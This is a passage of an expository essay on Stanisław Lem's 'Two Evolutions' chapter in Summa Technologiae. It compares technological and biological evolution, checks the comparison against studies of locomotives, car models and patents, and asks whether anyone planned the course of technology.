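# Stanisław Lem's "Two Evolutions": does technology develop beyond human steering?

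## Lem's book and the question it asks about technology

*Summa Technologiae* is a long book of essays on what science and technology might make possible. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) published it in Kraków in 1964. In its second chapter, "Two Evolutions", he compares the development of technology as a whole, which he calls technoevolution, with the evolution of species, or bioevolution. He asks whether people direct technology or it carries them along.

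Readers outside Poland know Lem mostly as a novelist, above all for *Solaris* (1961), but he trained in medicine. The Soviet occupation of Lviv in 1939 interrupted his studies, and his Jewish family narrowly escaped the Nazis after the invasion of 1941, as Konior recounts in *Existential Technologies*, an essay on the *Summa*. After the war Lem joined Mieczysław Choynowski's seminar for research assistants at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. According to *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanislawa Lema* (2025), he took part from 1948 until it ended in 1950. Choynowski asked research institutions in Canada and the United States for books, and among those Lem read there was *Cybernetics* (1948) by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. Lem learned his English from it, dictionary in hand, "almost like Champollion deciphering the hieroglyphs", as he put it in an interview that Majewski quotes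 in *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018).

The authorities did not share his enthusiasm, as Michał Krzykawski's chapter in Hui's *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024) describes. As late as 1954, the editors of a Soviet philosophical dictionary called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience", and a Polish translation of the dictionary appeared a year later. Lem tried to slip the subject into a novel for teenagers under the made-up name "mechaneuristics", but the people deciding on publication noticed. The Polish political thaw came in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. Within a few years Polish publishers were publishing translations of Wiener, and in 1962 a Polish Cybernetics Society opened with a leading Party economist as its first president.

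Lem was already a popular author by the time of the thaw. Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, counts three science fiction books before 1956, two of them novels that became required reading in Polish schools. Lem's first book on cybernetics, *Dialogues* (1957), had almost no readers, and he later thought he had written it too early. In the early 1960s he travelled to Moscow and talked with astronomers and physicists. According to Konior, these contacts made the *Summa* possible, along with the easier access to English-language science that the thaw brought to the Soviet Union. Both probably help explain the book's breadth, but Lem had met its central ideas more than ten years earlier, in Choynowski's seminar.

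Lem wrote the *Summa* in 1963 and then kept revising it. Majewski lists Polish editions in 1964, 1967, 1974 and 1984; Lem dropped a chapter on art and technology after the first edition and expanded other chapters. The first complete English translation, by Joanna Zylinska, came out in 2013. She worked from the 1974 text, which she counts as the fourth edition and Majewski counts as the third. The English version therefore includes ten years of revisions that Lem made after Polish reviewers read the book in 1964.

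The title *Summa Technologiae* plays on Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* and has encouraged people to read the book as a set of prophecies. On his official website, Lem said he "did not write about what would happen but about what could happen." He compared the book to a climbing guide, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak.

### Cybernetics and its terms

Wiener named his science, cybernetics, after the Greek word for a helmsman, which comes from the verb "to steer". It is the study of control and communication in complex systems, living or mechanical. It grew partly out of wartime work on calculating trajectories. According to Majewski, it was prompted by the observation that the same mathematical formulas fitted some processes in calculating machines and some in the human nervous system. Lem's chapter depends on the hope that a similar correspondence exists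 between a species and an industry.

Feedback is a loop in which the result of a process acts back on the process. McGill University's *Tool Module* on cybernetics uses the example of a room thermostat set to 21 degrees Celsius. When the room cools, the heating comes on, and when the room warms up, the heating turns off again. This is negative feedback, which dampens changes, whereas positive feedback strengthens them. Hui illustrates positive feedback with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's example of a drinker for whom the first beer is a reason to have the second and the second a reason to have the third. In the opening chapter of the *Summa*, Lem describes the rivalry of East and West as a system of positive feedback with only a very small negative component.

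The thermostat also illustrates the difference between regulating a process and steering it, which matters for everything Lem says about control. A thermostat keeps the temperature within bounds, but a person has to choose that temperature and turn the dial from outside, for example to 25 degrees. A society could likewise regulate a process well even if it were hopeless at steering it.

Homeostasis is the ability of an organism or a society to keep itself going while things around it change. The human body, for example, holds its temperature near 37 degrees by sweating in summer and shivering in winter. In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem defines homeostasis as aiming for equilibrium, "or for continued existence despite the ongoing changes", and he counts shells, wings, fangs and body heat among its products. He also includes technologies, which he sees as organs that people have added to themselves,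 so that a stove and a winter coat serve the same purpose as fur. Unlike most animals, people mainly alter their surroundings and leave their bodies as they were.

A self-organizing system builds and changes its own structure without an outside planner. A footpath across a lawn is a small example. One person cuts the corner, the flattened grass makes that route slightly easier for the next person, and after a month there is a path that nobody planned. Lem applies the term both to life on Earth as a whole and to the whole of human technical activity.

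### Evolution, with and without a breeder

Biological evolution needs three conditions. Individuals differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and some individuals leave more offspring than others because of how they differ (selection). In a snowy country, paler hares escape foxes more often and have more young. Their young tend to be pale, so the population whitens over many generations.

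In the wild, the surroundings determine which animals breed, but people can select them too. A shepherd who wants more wool breeds from the sheep with the heaviest fleeces, and in time the whole flock carries more wool. The shepherd does not create the differences between lambs and can only choose among those that turn up. Over three hundred years, shepherds who each keep the best animals of the season can produce a breed that none of them imagined. Selection by breeders is therefore hard to classify as either evolution or design, because people choose deliberately at every step but may never have intended the overall result.

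Evolution by natural selection doesn't strictly require living things. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) quotes a talk from around 1867 in which the young Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, imagined a machine that could make others like itself. The copies would vary slightly by accident, and those that best suited their environment would find fuel most easily and keep running longest. Natural selection, which he said "involves only purely mechanical agencies", would then be fully at work.

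The English writer Samuel Butler had already compared machines with species in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter published in a New Zealand newspaper on 13 June 1863. He argued that machinery had developed far faster than animals or plants ever did, and that people were "creating our own successors".

### Technology, including the goals nobody had

In his first chapter, Lem defines technologies as means of bringing about goals that a society sets collectively, within the limits of its knowledge and social abilities. He also includes "those goals that no one has identified at the outset", which most definitions would leave out.

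The phrase is odd, because a goal that nobody has identified is hardly a goal. Lem seems to be stretching the word to cover results, and his examples support this reading. Alchemists looked for the philosopher's stone and invented porcelain. The physicists who discovered atomic energy made it possible to destroy life on Earth, though that was not their aim. Lem writes that goals split and that one often replaces another, so a civilization contains everything its members wanted and much that nobody planned.

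Lem thinks conscious purpose plays a larger role in technology as knowledge grows, and lucky accidents like porcelain become rarer. The surprises that remain can still be enormous, "almost apocalyptic" in scale. His definition therefore already contains the claim that people increasingly intend what they do with technology but still do not know all of what they are doing. Because the definition also counts unplanned results as part of technology, it is true by definition that technology as a whole was never fully planned. The interesting question is then how large the unplanned part is and whether it can shrink.

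### "Who causes whom?"

Lem poses the leading question of "Two Evolutions" a page or so into the chapter: "Who causes whom? Does technology cause us, or do we cause it?" Konior translates the same lines as a question about control: "Is technology controlling us, or are we controlling it?" It could easily be true that people cause all technology but control rather little of it, just as parents cause their children but do not control them past a certain age. Lem next asks whether technology leads people wherever it wishes, "even to perdition", or whether they can make it bend. Konior's wording suits this next question better because it is also about control.

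The most troublesome of Lem's further questions is what drives people to pursue their aims, if not technical thought itself. A person who wants a faster car, for example, already lives among cars. If technology helps form the wishes that people then try to impose on it, no human will independent of technology is steering it. Lem next asks whether the relation between humanity and technology is always the same or changes through history. If it can change, people might steer technology in the future even if they have not done so in the past. He wonders whether humanity will gain the upper hand, choosing freely among technical means, or whether technology will, since automation might end by removing humans from its territory.

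Lem also asks whether there are technologies that people can imagine but never build, and if so, whether the obstacle lies in the structure of the world or in human limits. He asks whether civilization could have developed in a direction other than a technical one, and whether the human path is typical of the universe or an aberration. He warns that his search will not always yield unequivocal answers.

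### De Latil's ladder of effectors

He begins the search with a classification. An effector, in cybernetics, is anything capable of acting, or more plainly a mechanism that produces effects. The French writer Pierre de Latil had sorted effectors by how much freedom they have in his book *Thinking by Machine*, and Lem summarizes the scheme, leaving out some details of the sorting that he considers highly contentious. Rung by rung, Lem's version goes like this:

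1. A simple tool, such as a hammer. It does nothing until someone swings it.
2. A complex tool, such as an adding machine. Somebody starts it and it carries out a fixed operation.
3. A tool with a link to its environment, such as an automatic fire detector. It goes off by itself when there is a fire, but it has no feedback, since the alarm does nothing to the flames.
4. A self-regulating machine, such as a steam engine with a governor.
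5. A machine whose goal can vary, because people can program it from outside. Lem's example is the "electric brain", the computer of his day.
6. A system that programs itself. Animals and human beings belong here.
7. A system that can change its own organization in order to reach its goals. The example is a living species in the course of evolution.
8. A system that can also choose the material from which it builds itself.

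De Latil calls effectors without feedback "determined" and those with it, from the steam engine up to the human being, "organized". James Watt fitted a governor to a steam engine in 1788, and the *Course Handout* on the basics of cybernetics explains how it works. When a heavy load slows the engine, a pair of spinning balls drops and lets in more steam. When the engine runs too fast, the same linkage cuts the steam back. The engine holds its speed with nobody at the valve, but like the thermostat it cannot set its own target. A computer's user can change its task without rebuilding it, and an animal functions without a user.

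At the level above the human being, the species has a different kind of freedom. A person can change plans, habits and beliefs but does not choose the layout of their body. A species can change even that over generations, as when the descendants of land-walking animals lost their hind legs, gained flukes and became whales over millions of years. De Latil calls this a "who" freedom, because the system can change what it is as well as what it does. But a species cannot change its material, and whales are still made of the same sort of living cells as their four-legged ancestors.

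De Latil had to turn to cosmology for an example of the eighth rung, citing the astronomer Fred Hoyle's theory that matter comes into being spontaneously in space. Lem thinks technical evolution is a much less hypothetical example and easier to check. In a single sentence, he argues that technoevolution is self-organizing, because it has feedback and its program comes "from within"; that it can transform itself completely, as a species can; and that it can choose its materials, "since technology has at its disposal everything the Universe contains". Examples are easy to supply. Cars changed where people live, which changed what sort of cars they wanted. Bridge builders went from timber and stone to iron and then to steel and concrete, a switch that no lineage of animals could make.

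Lem then adds a higher rung of his own, so technoevolution ends up only near the top. Even a system that can draw on the whole universe for materials is limited to what he calls its "parts catalog". A still freer system would create materials that are not in the catalog. Lem remarks that a theosophist might call such a system God, but Lem does not need that hypothesis. The universe does not make everything it could. Typewriters were always possible, for example, but no star has ever produced one. Some states of matter and energy may likewise be possible even though they have not yet occurred anywhere, and Lem concludes that people could produce subatomic particles that do not normally exist. So technology may one day reach the highest rung.

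An effector is by definition something that acts, so giving technoevolution a rung on the ladder already treats it as one acting system. Hammers, steam engines and animals are single things that one can point to. A species is harder to point to because it is spread over many bodies and generations, and technology is harder still because it includes tools, factories and all the people who design, buy, forbid and repair them. Lem can reply that these parts do act on one another through feedback, and that biologists speak of a species adapting without supposing that it wants anything. That is a fair defense of the vocabulary, but it does not show who exercises the freedom that the ladder measures. For example, particular engineers and ironmasters chose to build bridges with iron, but Lem's ladder represents this as a choice by technology.

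Someone who doubts that technology is a single system will therefore want to reject the question "Who causes whom?" rather than answer it, and nothing in the classification would change that person's mind. Lem leaves some room for this doubt when he grants, later in the chapter, that technical evolution is not "people-free", though he adds "for the time being at least".

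## How Lem compares technological and biological evolution

Lem begins the comparison by describing the history of a new species for about a page, in rather grand language and without a single example. He then apologizes for the style and reveals that he had to be vague because he was describing biological and technical evolution at the same time.

In both technological and biological evolution, Lem writes, a new form arrives almost unnoticed, because it is small and clumsy and looks like whatever came before it. A new principle "initially deserves pity more than enthusiasm". His examples are the first birds, which were feathered lizards that fluttered more than they flew, and the first cars, which were coaches with the shaft cut off. Early motor vehicles were slower than horses, and early radio was less fun to listen to than a gramophone.

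Then the surroundings change a little and the newcomer spreads. Where it finds open territory, it branches rapidly into many specialized forms, a process biologists call radiation. Grazing mammals did this on the steppe, and so did the car on the roads, where it pushed out the stagecoach and gave rise to the bus, the truck, the bulldozer and the tank. Lem also sees something like the contest between predator and prey. When helicopters became serious rivals on short flights, airplane designers responded with a winged aircraft that could take off vertically.

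An established form under threat tends to grow larger. Lem compares the last zeppelins of the 1930s with brontosaurs, and adds that steam freight trains also became gigantic before diesel and electric locomotives replaced them. Other forms survive by specializing. After television arrived, manufacturers turned to pocket radios and high-fidelity sets, and cinemas installed larger screens, some of which wrapped around the audience. A few descendants of a displaced form may persist in a niche where competition is weak. Lem imagined that air-cushion vehicles might replace the car and leave the motor lawnmower as its last surviving relative.

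Lem's account of how a technology begins is fairly easy to check, and some cases don't fit it well. The first electronic computers, for example, filled whole rooms, and later ones were smaller. His account of decline is harder to check because it allows so many versions. Under pressure from television, cinema screens grew and radios got smaller, and he says that some threatened species also "head toward dwarfism". A technology fits the account if it grows, shrinks or splits into varieties before it disappears, which leaves few outcomes that could count against it.

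### Tail fins and peacocks

Some animal features don't help the animal survive. A peacock's tail makes escape harder, but peahens prefer males with fine tails, so those males leave more young. Lem thinks fashion plays the same role in technology as this sexual selection does in biology. Engineering determines much of a car's design. For example, a car with a front engine and rear-wheel drive needs a tunnel through the cabin for the shaft. But the maker is free to design the tail fins and chrome to please the buyer. Fashion works much faster than sexual selection because manufacturers can bring out new models every year.

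The difference in speed is a bigger problem for the comparison than Lem admits. Schmauks, in *Kulturethologische Aspekte in Stanislaw Lems "Summa technologiae"*, points out that the peacock's tail could develop only because many generations of peahens had the same taste. Fashion changes quickly, and trend scouts, designers and firms steer it on purpose. A phone maker wants last year's model to look old, because otherwise people would keep the one they have, but no one has a similar interest in changing peahens' taste.

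Lem's other example of outward resemblance is mimicry. Harmless insects look like dangerous ones, and some butterflies have wing spots like the eyes of a cat. In technology, nineteenth-century metalworkers gave bridges, street lanterns and locomotive funnels the shapes of plants, and by the 1960s pens, cigarette lighters and typewriters had streamlined bodies imitating aircraft. Lem concedes that this imitation lacks the "profound justification" it has in nature. Birds eat a harmless fly less often if it looks like a wasp, but streamlining doesn't make a typewriter work better. It may make the typewriter sell better, though fashion would again explain that.

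### Why the two should be alike

Lem argues that the two evolutions are alike because both are material processes with nearly the same degrees of freedom and similar dynamic laws, and both take place in self-organizing systems. Such systems make "progress", by which he means that their capacity for homeostasis increases. Their direct goal is an "ultrastable" equilibrium. In cybernetics, an ultrastable system can rearrange itself until it is stable again after a disturbance too large for its usual responses.

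This would explain the similarities if self-organizing systems generally went through radiation, gigantism and survival in side branches, but Lem does not show that they do. A footpath across a lawn also organizes itself, but it does not grow to a giant size when somebody lays a pavement next to it. Competition for limited room seems a likelier common cause, since species and products both face it and nearly all of Lem's accounts of decline involve a rival.

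### Cause, method and morality

Lem then turns to the differences, beginning with the question "Who causes whom?" He answers that nature causes bioevolution and man causes technical evolution, but he spends most of the passage on the origin of life. He writes that the building blocks of proteins could easily have formed in the primeval ocean, but that enzymes, which drive the chemistry of the cell, are much harder to explain. Even an Earth with five times its radius, made entirely of protein solution, would not have had enough mass to produce the right ones by accident.

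If life was a lottery win of that kind, engineers have little hope of building anything as complex on purpose. Lem writes that "luckily" the lottery view is false, and that people believe it because they know only very simple machines and very complex organisms, with nothing in between. He thinks that matter organizes itself in stages in many places in the universe and that life is one typical result, so designers could learn how this happens. His suspicion is reasonable, but he offers no experiment to support it, and his use of "luckily" suggests that he very much wants it to be true.

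Lem writes most about the difference in method. He estimates that evolution took around two billion years, at least half its total time, to produce the cell. Trilobites, chamomile, crocodiles and people all consist of cells with the same basic structure. Every later change had to be useful immediately, because there was no engineer to stop an organism and redesign it. Evolution also lost good designs, which is why humans cannot regenerate like amphibians or keep renewing their teeth like rodents.

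Unlike biological evolution, people can drop one technology and move on to another, and they choose their materials freely. But what they make is narrow. Pliers, drills and hammers each copy a single movement of the human hand. Nature produced its most versatile material at the beginning, and technology had nothing comparable when Lem was writing. He considered living matter "head and shoulders above" human engineering.

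For a long time inventors worked much as evolution does. They built steam engines before thermodynamics existed and bridges before anyone could do the calculations. Even in the Second World War, German engineers found the shape of the V2 rocket by testing models in a wind tunnel, because they had no theory of its supersonic flight. Unlike evolution, an inventor learns from each failure which way not to go, so the route zigzags but has a direction. Theory changes the method more deeply, since nobody could build a nuclear reactor by trial and error. If Lem is right, the comparison with evolution should fit Edison's workshop better than a reactor laboratory, and should fit less well as theory advances.

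Lem calls bioevolution "beyond all doubt an amoral process" and says that technical evolution is not. He starts from the familiar view that technology supplies the means and only the choice among them deserves praise or blame, but soon says this distinction cannot last, because technology also shapes the people who judge. He argues that killing is so serious partly because nobody can undo it. If doctors could bring back the dead, people would still disapprove of killing but would treat it more like a slap. So people judge technology morally, though they would never judge natural selection that way, and they use standards that technology has helped to form.

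### Crossbreeding

In a note to the chapter, Lem considers drawing technical evolution as a family tree. It would look much like the tree of life, with a single trunk and an ever denser crown, except that its branches would keep growing back together. Species cannot cross once they are established, but any two areas of human activity can, as cybernetics has with medicine and mathematics with biology. Lem concludes that technoevolution keeps accelerating and is much faster than bioevolution.

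Lem gives no formula, but simple arithmetic shows why crossing might have this effect. If each species splits in two at a steady rate, a world with twice as many species produces twice as many new ones. If every pair of technologies has the same small chance of yielding another, the number of new technologies depends on the number of pairs. Ten technologies make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of technologies roughly quadruples the number of new ones. In practice most pairs are useless and somebody has to try the promising ones, so the real effect must be weaker.

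Crossing also makes the course of technology hard to predict. Lem says nobody could have foreseen cybernetics. Physicists knew about neutrinos long before they realized how much these particles matter in the life of stars. He adds that progress reduces the ignorance people are unaware of and increases the number of questions they know they cannot answer.

The contrast with biology is too sharp, however. Bacteria pass genes to one another outside the line from parent to offspring, and hybrids between species are common in plants and not rare in animals, as *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) points out. Whole lineages have also merged. Mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy, come from such a merger, so the universal cell that Lem admired is itself partly a crossbreed. Crossing is still far easier in technology, where a designer can borrow from both a jet engine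 and a flower.

*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) used the technology codes that the US Patent Office assigned to patents from 1790 to 2010. It found that inventors introduced new combinations of technologies, as opposed to refining old ones, at a constant rate. This supports Lem's view that crossing technologies is a normal part of invention, but a steady rate is not in itself evidence of acceleration.

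*Anchored Exploration in Product Evolution* (Nguyen and Jeong, 2026) presents something close to Lem's tree for 102,465 semiconductor products, grouped into 45,996 design families. The researchers gave each family at most one parent, the earlier family in the same product category that resembled it most. They then looked for cases where a family had a function, such as a USB interface, that none of its recorded ancestors had but an earlier family outside its ancestry did. They found 1,462 possible borrowings, which linked 959 pairs of families. In 298 of those pairs, the two families belonged to different product categories.

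The true number could be much higher, because only about 5 percent of the products had usable information on named functions. But a link shows only that another family had the function first, and the designers may never have looked at that family. The tree is also partly an assumption, since the method does not allow a family to have two parents. So the figures confirm that a strict family tree leaves something out, but they do not show how far technology differs from life in this respect.

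### What selects a car?

Lem often uses the car as an example, so it is a fair test of whether technology meets the three conditions for evolution. Cars vary because engineers and stylists propose different engines, bodies and trims, though unlike mutations, these changes are made for a purpose. Inheritance is looser than in biology. A new model takes over drawings, factory tooling and trained workers from the old one, but its designers can also copy a rival's car or an airplane. Cars do not have offspring, but managers build more of the models that sell well.

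Selection is the least developed part of Lem's account. Engineers discard some designs on the test track, and managers cancel others before the public sees them. Buyers choose among the rest, except those a government has banned. These groups want different things, so a car that pleases one may fail with another. Lem mentions buyers when he discusses fashion, but says it is usually impossible to tell how much they determined a shape and how much the designer did. He doesn't identify what selects for gigantism, and writes that threatened species grow "as if" size could protect them.

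Doubling every dimension of an airship gives it eight times the gas and lift for only four times the skin, so builders had a reason to build bigger from the start, with or without competition from airplanes. The late zeppelin's resemblance to a brontosaur may therefore have nothing to do with a threat.

Lem doesn't ask who paid for the zeppelins or who bought the tickets, which one would need to know to find out. Frelik (2013), in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae as Impossible Utopia*, considers the book severely compromised because it ignores the social, economic and political setting of technology. This criticism is hard to answer when applied to the comparison of the two evolutions, because technologies are selected in that setting.

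### Locomotives and car models

Strotz and Lieberman (2023), in *The end of the line*, have since tested Lem's example of steam locomotives. They used a database of about 16,000 locomotive types, nearly every one ever built, to track pulling power from 1829 to 1964. Average pulling power showed no consistent trend until 1881, when the first electric tramway in a major city opened at Gross-Lichterfelde near Berlin. The average then rose until 1945. Builders eventually ran into physical limits, as couplers broke under the strain and the largest engines had trouble fitting through tunnels.

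So steam locomotives did grow once rivals existed, as Lem said. But the most powerful ones date from around the First World War, well before diesels took over, so they were not quite the last to be built. Strotz and Lieberman found a similar pattern in the Borophaginae, an extinct group of North American dogs, whose trend in body size also began to change direction when a direct competitor appeared.

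The close timing is suspicious, because one suburban tramway seems unlikely to have made engineers in Pennsylvania build stronger locomotives more or less at once. Strotz and Lieberman checked whether economic depressions and the world wars could account for the changes, and found only brief effects. They did not test cheaper steel or heavier track, which would also have allowed stronger engines. They treat the likeness between locomotives and a group of animals as only a strong analogy, because locomotives do not share a single line of descent and cannot form new species.

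Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied cars in *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*. They collected 3,575 car and truck models from 172 manufacturers, sold in the United States between 1896 and 2014, and treated a model's first year of production as its birth and its last as its death. They then used a statistical method from the study of fossils to estimate the rates at which models appeared and disappeared. Both rates fell about fourfold over the period. Since the 1980s, more models have disappeared than appeared. By 2014, for every 100 models on sale, about 10 were introduced and about 12 withdrawn each year.

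Lem wrote that the car had not yet reached its peak. Judging by the number of models, the American car seems to have passed its peak since then, at least in variety. Gjesfjeld and colleagues expected electric and hybrid cars to diversify over the following three to four decades, but they based this forecast on only 47 models.

They also compared three possible influences on the rates: oil prices, economic growth and competition, measured by the number of other models on the market. Competition fitted the data far better than the other two. In a crowded market, manufacturers introduced fewer new models relative to the number on sale, as one would expect. But they also withdrew fewer, which is odd if competition caused models to be withdrawn.

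This kind of study makes the evolutionary vocabulary more precise and can show that a particular pattern, such as a radiation, took place, but it explains much less about why. The method needs only the dates of each model and the assumption that new models arise from existing ones, so it includes nothing about what one car inherits from another or who rejected the discontinued models. A planning ministry that approved and canceled every model would also leave a record of when models were introduced and discontinued. The figures therefore cannot show whether the car industry evolved in Lem's sense or simply changed.

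### How seriously Lem meant it

Lem may never have quite made up his mind about the analogy. Wittenberg (2013), in *Indecision and Splendid Excess*, argues that this indecision is a strength of the book and perhaps its philosophical essence. He hears several voices in the prose. One sounds like a strict sociobiologist, while others tell anecdotes or make fun of the biological comparisons. Wittenberg compares them to the accidentally duplicated Ijon Tichys, copies of Lem's space traveler who bicker among themselves in *The Star Diaries* (quoted in Leś, 2015, *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*).

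An ironic reading suits the opening of the comparison very well, with its pompous paragraph and apology. It suits the note on crossbreeding less well, because there Lem makes a plain claim about speed and gives a reason for it. It also doesn't explain why the zeppelins grew.

Majewski takes the book's claims more at face value, though he considers them utopian. He grants that the analogy is vague, but thinks it was very fruitful because it undermined the distinction between the natural and the artificial at a time when hardly anyone doubted it. If the same kind of process produces wings and airplanes, it also becomes harder to distinguish discovering a thing from inventing it. He exaggerates the analogy's novelty somewhat, since Samuel Butler had compared machines with species a century earlier. He also cites the Wright brothers as designers who took nothing from birds, but they did watch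 how birds twisted their wings.

Majewski also warns against reading Lem as a follower of Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who saw evolution as a general law of progress that applied to societies too. Lem does not describe societies this way, and he does not think evolution is heading toward perfection. He puts "progress" in quotation marks and uses it to mean only a gain in homeostasis, which cockroaches maintain very well.

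## Lem's case that no one has planned the course of technology

Lem thinks nobody chose where technology is heading, which is a separate claim from saying that it is not heading toward perfection. His reasons are spread over the first two chapters of the *Summa*, with an important part in the fourth, and they support different conclusions. Some show that nobody planned the course of technology, while others concern whether people could have foreseen it or can judge it independently now.

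### Farming had no Einstein

"Two Evolutions" opens with very old technologies. They clearly served a purpose, but Lem finds no individual designers behind them, and the people who used them often believed they worked by magic. Healers, for example, thought a herb worked because of the words they recited while picking it.

Lem's main example is the Neolithic revolution, the shift from hunting and gathering to settled farming, which he ranks with the atomic revolution in cultural importance. No "Einstein of the Stone Age" thought of farming and persuaded everyone else to adopt it. The change took many generations, and people hardly noticed it within a lifetime. Each generation saw the technology it inherited as being as natural as the sunrise. The first people to sow grain may have wanted a more reliable food supply, but they cannot have wanted cities or taxes, because they had no idea such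 things were possible.

Lem thinks something similar is still true of every great technology, because its effects on habits and ethics outlast the people who introduce it. He admits that a large group can now pursue a goal almost as deliberately as one person can. His argument therefore allows for inventors who know what they are building. Carl Benz knew in the 1880s that he was building a motor car, but he could not have intended the American suburbs that cars later helped create.

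In *Race et histoire* (1952), the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argues against the idea that early people made their inventions by accident. Pottery is harder than it looks. The potter has to find a suitable clay, mix it with the right inert material, keep the wet pot from collapsing, and work out the fuel and firing time. In his view, chance played no greater part in the origin of farming than in the discovery of penicillin. Westerners knew of electricity for some 2,500 years, but that knowledge produced no results until people like Ampère and Faraday investigated it deliberately.

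This is compatible with Lem's account, though it seems to contradict it. Someone who saved the seed of the best plants knew what she was doing and may have been as clever as Pasteur, but she did not know that she was starting agriculture. Lem's case requires only that people planned individual steps without anyone planning the overall result.

### Unwanted results

Lem contrasts human technology with the creation story in Genesis, where God says "let there be light" and gets only light. People also get results they didn't want, as the discoverers of atomic energy did when it led to the bomb. Even peaceful atomic power, which was expected to bring independence from coal and oil, produced radioactive waste that nobody knew what to do with.

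Lem claims that surprises become rarer but bigger as knowledge grows, though he offers no count of them as evidence. The claim is still plausible, because the knowledge that clears up small misunderstandings also gives people access to larger forces. A nuclear planner's mistake might burn down a continent rather than the workshop an alchemist might have lost.

Experts did not reliably see the consequences coming either. In a 1948 book on the development of atomic weapons up to 1960, the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a leading authority on the subject, predicted that they would stay in the kiloton range because no target would be worth a bigger bomb. Yet the Austrian physicist Hans Thirring had already described the theory of the hydrogen bomb in a 1946 book, which even Lem had come across in Poland. Such foresight is not much help to a society that can't tell which forecaster to believe.

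The chapter contains a long indictment of technology, but Lem says at the end of the passage that he is reporting other people's views. These critics say that atomic energy arrived too early, and that so did space travel, which uses up money in a world that already shares its income unfairly. They say that medicine has caused a surge in population by lowering the death rate, that the mass media have turned from distributing culture to producing junk, and that people have become prisoners of what they made. Lem replies that the critics want contradictory things, such as longer lives without more people, or energy that could move mountains without harming a fly.

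He also rejects their premise that technology has strayed from some proper path, though he accepts part of the evidence. After centuries of such productive activity, he writes, some "undeniably harmful consequences" were bound to appear alongside the desirable ones. Even if some harm is inevitable, that does not excuse any particular harm, such as a factory owner dumping mercury in a river.

### From mechanics to electricity

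Lem says nobody programmed the direction of technology as a whole, before or after the Industrial Revolution. Technology went from mechanics, where designers took the regular motion of the planets as their model, through heat engines to electricity. Science meanwhile moved from laws about single objects to statistical laws, and from artificially simple cases to complex ones.

It is hard to see who could have planned this sequence. James Watt could not have aimed at an electrical industry, because he died before Faraday discovered how to make a current by moving a magnet near a wire. But Lem adds that the sequence looks like a string of lucky accidents only when one examines the inventions separately. He thinks the whole sequence would look "extremely probable and typical" beside the history of other civilizations in the universe.

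This is a guess, because we have no other civilization to compare with ours. If technology takes much the same course on every planet, the lack of a planner may have made little difference to the result, which is awkward for anyone hoping to steer it. Lem warns in his third chapter that the more alike civilizations turned out to be, the more illusory their freedom of choice would be.

### Why the Industrial Revolution began in the West

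Several societies came close to rapid technical progress and then stopped, which is odd if the course of technology is so typical. Indian metalworkers made the iron pillar in Delhi, which has gone some 1,600 years without rusting. The Chinese invented gunpowder and paper. Neither society had anything like an industrial revolution as a result, and Lem asks what the "first cause" of Europe's was.

Lem thinks war has mostly sped up technology rather than directed it. Weapons makers used the physics of Galileo and Einstein, but it would be absurd to look for a military origin of that physics.

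Even the speed of technological development can be raised only so far by spending more money, as Lem shows with the Apollo program. The Americans had decided to spend twenty billion dollars on landing people on the Moon around 1969. Lem thinks they could have done it for far less by waiting another twenty years, because a technology in its early phase consumes disproportionate resources. But two hundred billion dollars would not have put anyone on the Moon within six months. The American government also chose a direction for a great deal of engineering when it picked the Moon over, say, the ocean floor, and Lem does not discuss that choice.

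Lem turns to Lévi-Strauss for the first cause, who compares the burst of invention to a chain reaction. In a lump of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction grows if each split leads to more than one other on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. Inventions might behave in the same way. If 100 inventions prompt 90 new ones, those prompt 81, and so on, the fiftieth round produces less than one. If 100 inventions prompt 110 and growth continues at the same rate, the fiftieth round produces more than eleven thousand. A small difference in how readily ideas lead to other ideas could therefore separate a society with gunpowder from one with an industrial revolution.

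Lévi-Strauss thinks such a reaction has happened only twice, once with farming and once with industry, and he uses roulette to explain why it is so rare. A gambler waiting for a long run of consecutive numbers has had 21 and 22 and needs 23. On a wheel with 37 numbers, his chance on the next spin is about 3 percent. If he pools his results with friends at nine other tables, the chance that at least one of the ten wheels lands on 23 is about 24 percent. Cultures pool their results through trade, migration and war. Renaissance Europe could draw on Greek, Roman, Germanic, Arab and Chinese influences. The peoples of the Americas were also in contact, but they had had less time to grow different from one another.

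The analogy leaves it unclear whether the industrial revolution had to happen. Lévi-Strauss is confident that it would eventually have appeared somewhere else if Europe had not started it, yet he also says that a given combination may come up on the first spin, on the millionth or never. Johnson, in *All Played Out*, emphasizes the second claim and reads Lévi-Strauss as saying that the combination could very well not have happened. Lem instead concludes from the analogy that the East would have had an industrial revolution sooner or later.

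The origin of farming also fits poorly with the comparison to roulette. According to Lévi-Strauss, farming began in the Aegean, Egypt, the Near East, the Indus valley and China within a thousand or two thousand years, after hundreds of thousands of years without it. Chance alone would rarely produce so many beginnings so close together. He infers that farming depended on conditions so general that people were unaware of them. This supports Lem's view that nobody planned it, but it also makes the process look much less random.

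Lem admires the model's simplicity but calls it "erroneous if we take it literally". In his analogy, a Martian watching a motorway might think it a law of chance that some cars turn back halfway, when one driver has forgotten his briefcase and another has an overheating engine. Lem wants to find the corresponding cause in history, and he suggests that it is social structure. Some societies restrict thought and action so much that they stifle invention, while others leave a little room for it. Rapid technical progress needs a permissive structure and enough technically curious people at the same time. Without both, a society may never get beyond Neolithic technology.

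As evidence, Lem compares feudal Europe with feudal Japan. He says the two were surprisingly alike, but small differences meant that Europeans, and not the Japanese, used new technology to destroy feudalism. He doesn't say what the differences were, so his amendment remains a sensible suggestion about where to look. He admits that only further research will clarify the matter.

### The information barrier

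Lem thinks that once technology is under way, a civilization acts "the way it has to act". Each stage depends on what the last one left behind. For example, if coal and oil had run out around 1900, people would probably not have had atomic energy by 1950, because developing it took enormous amounts of power.

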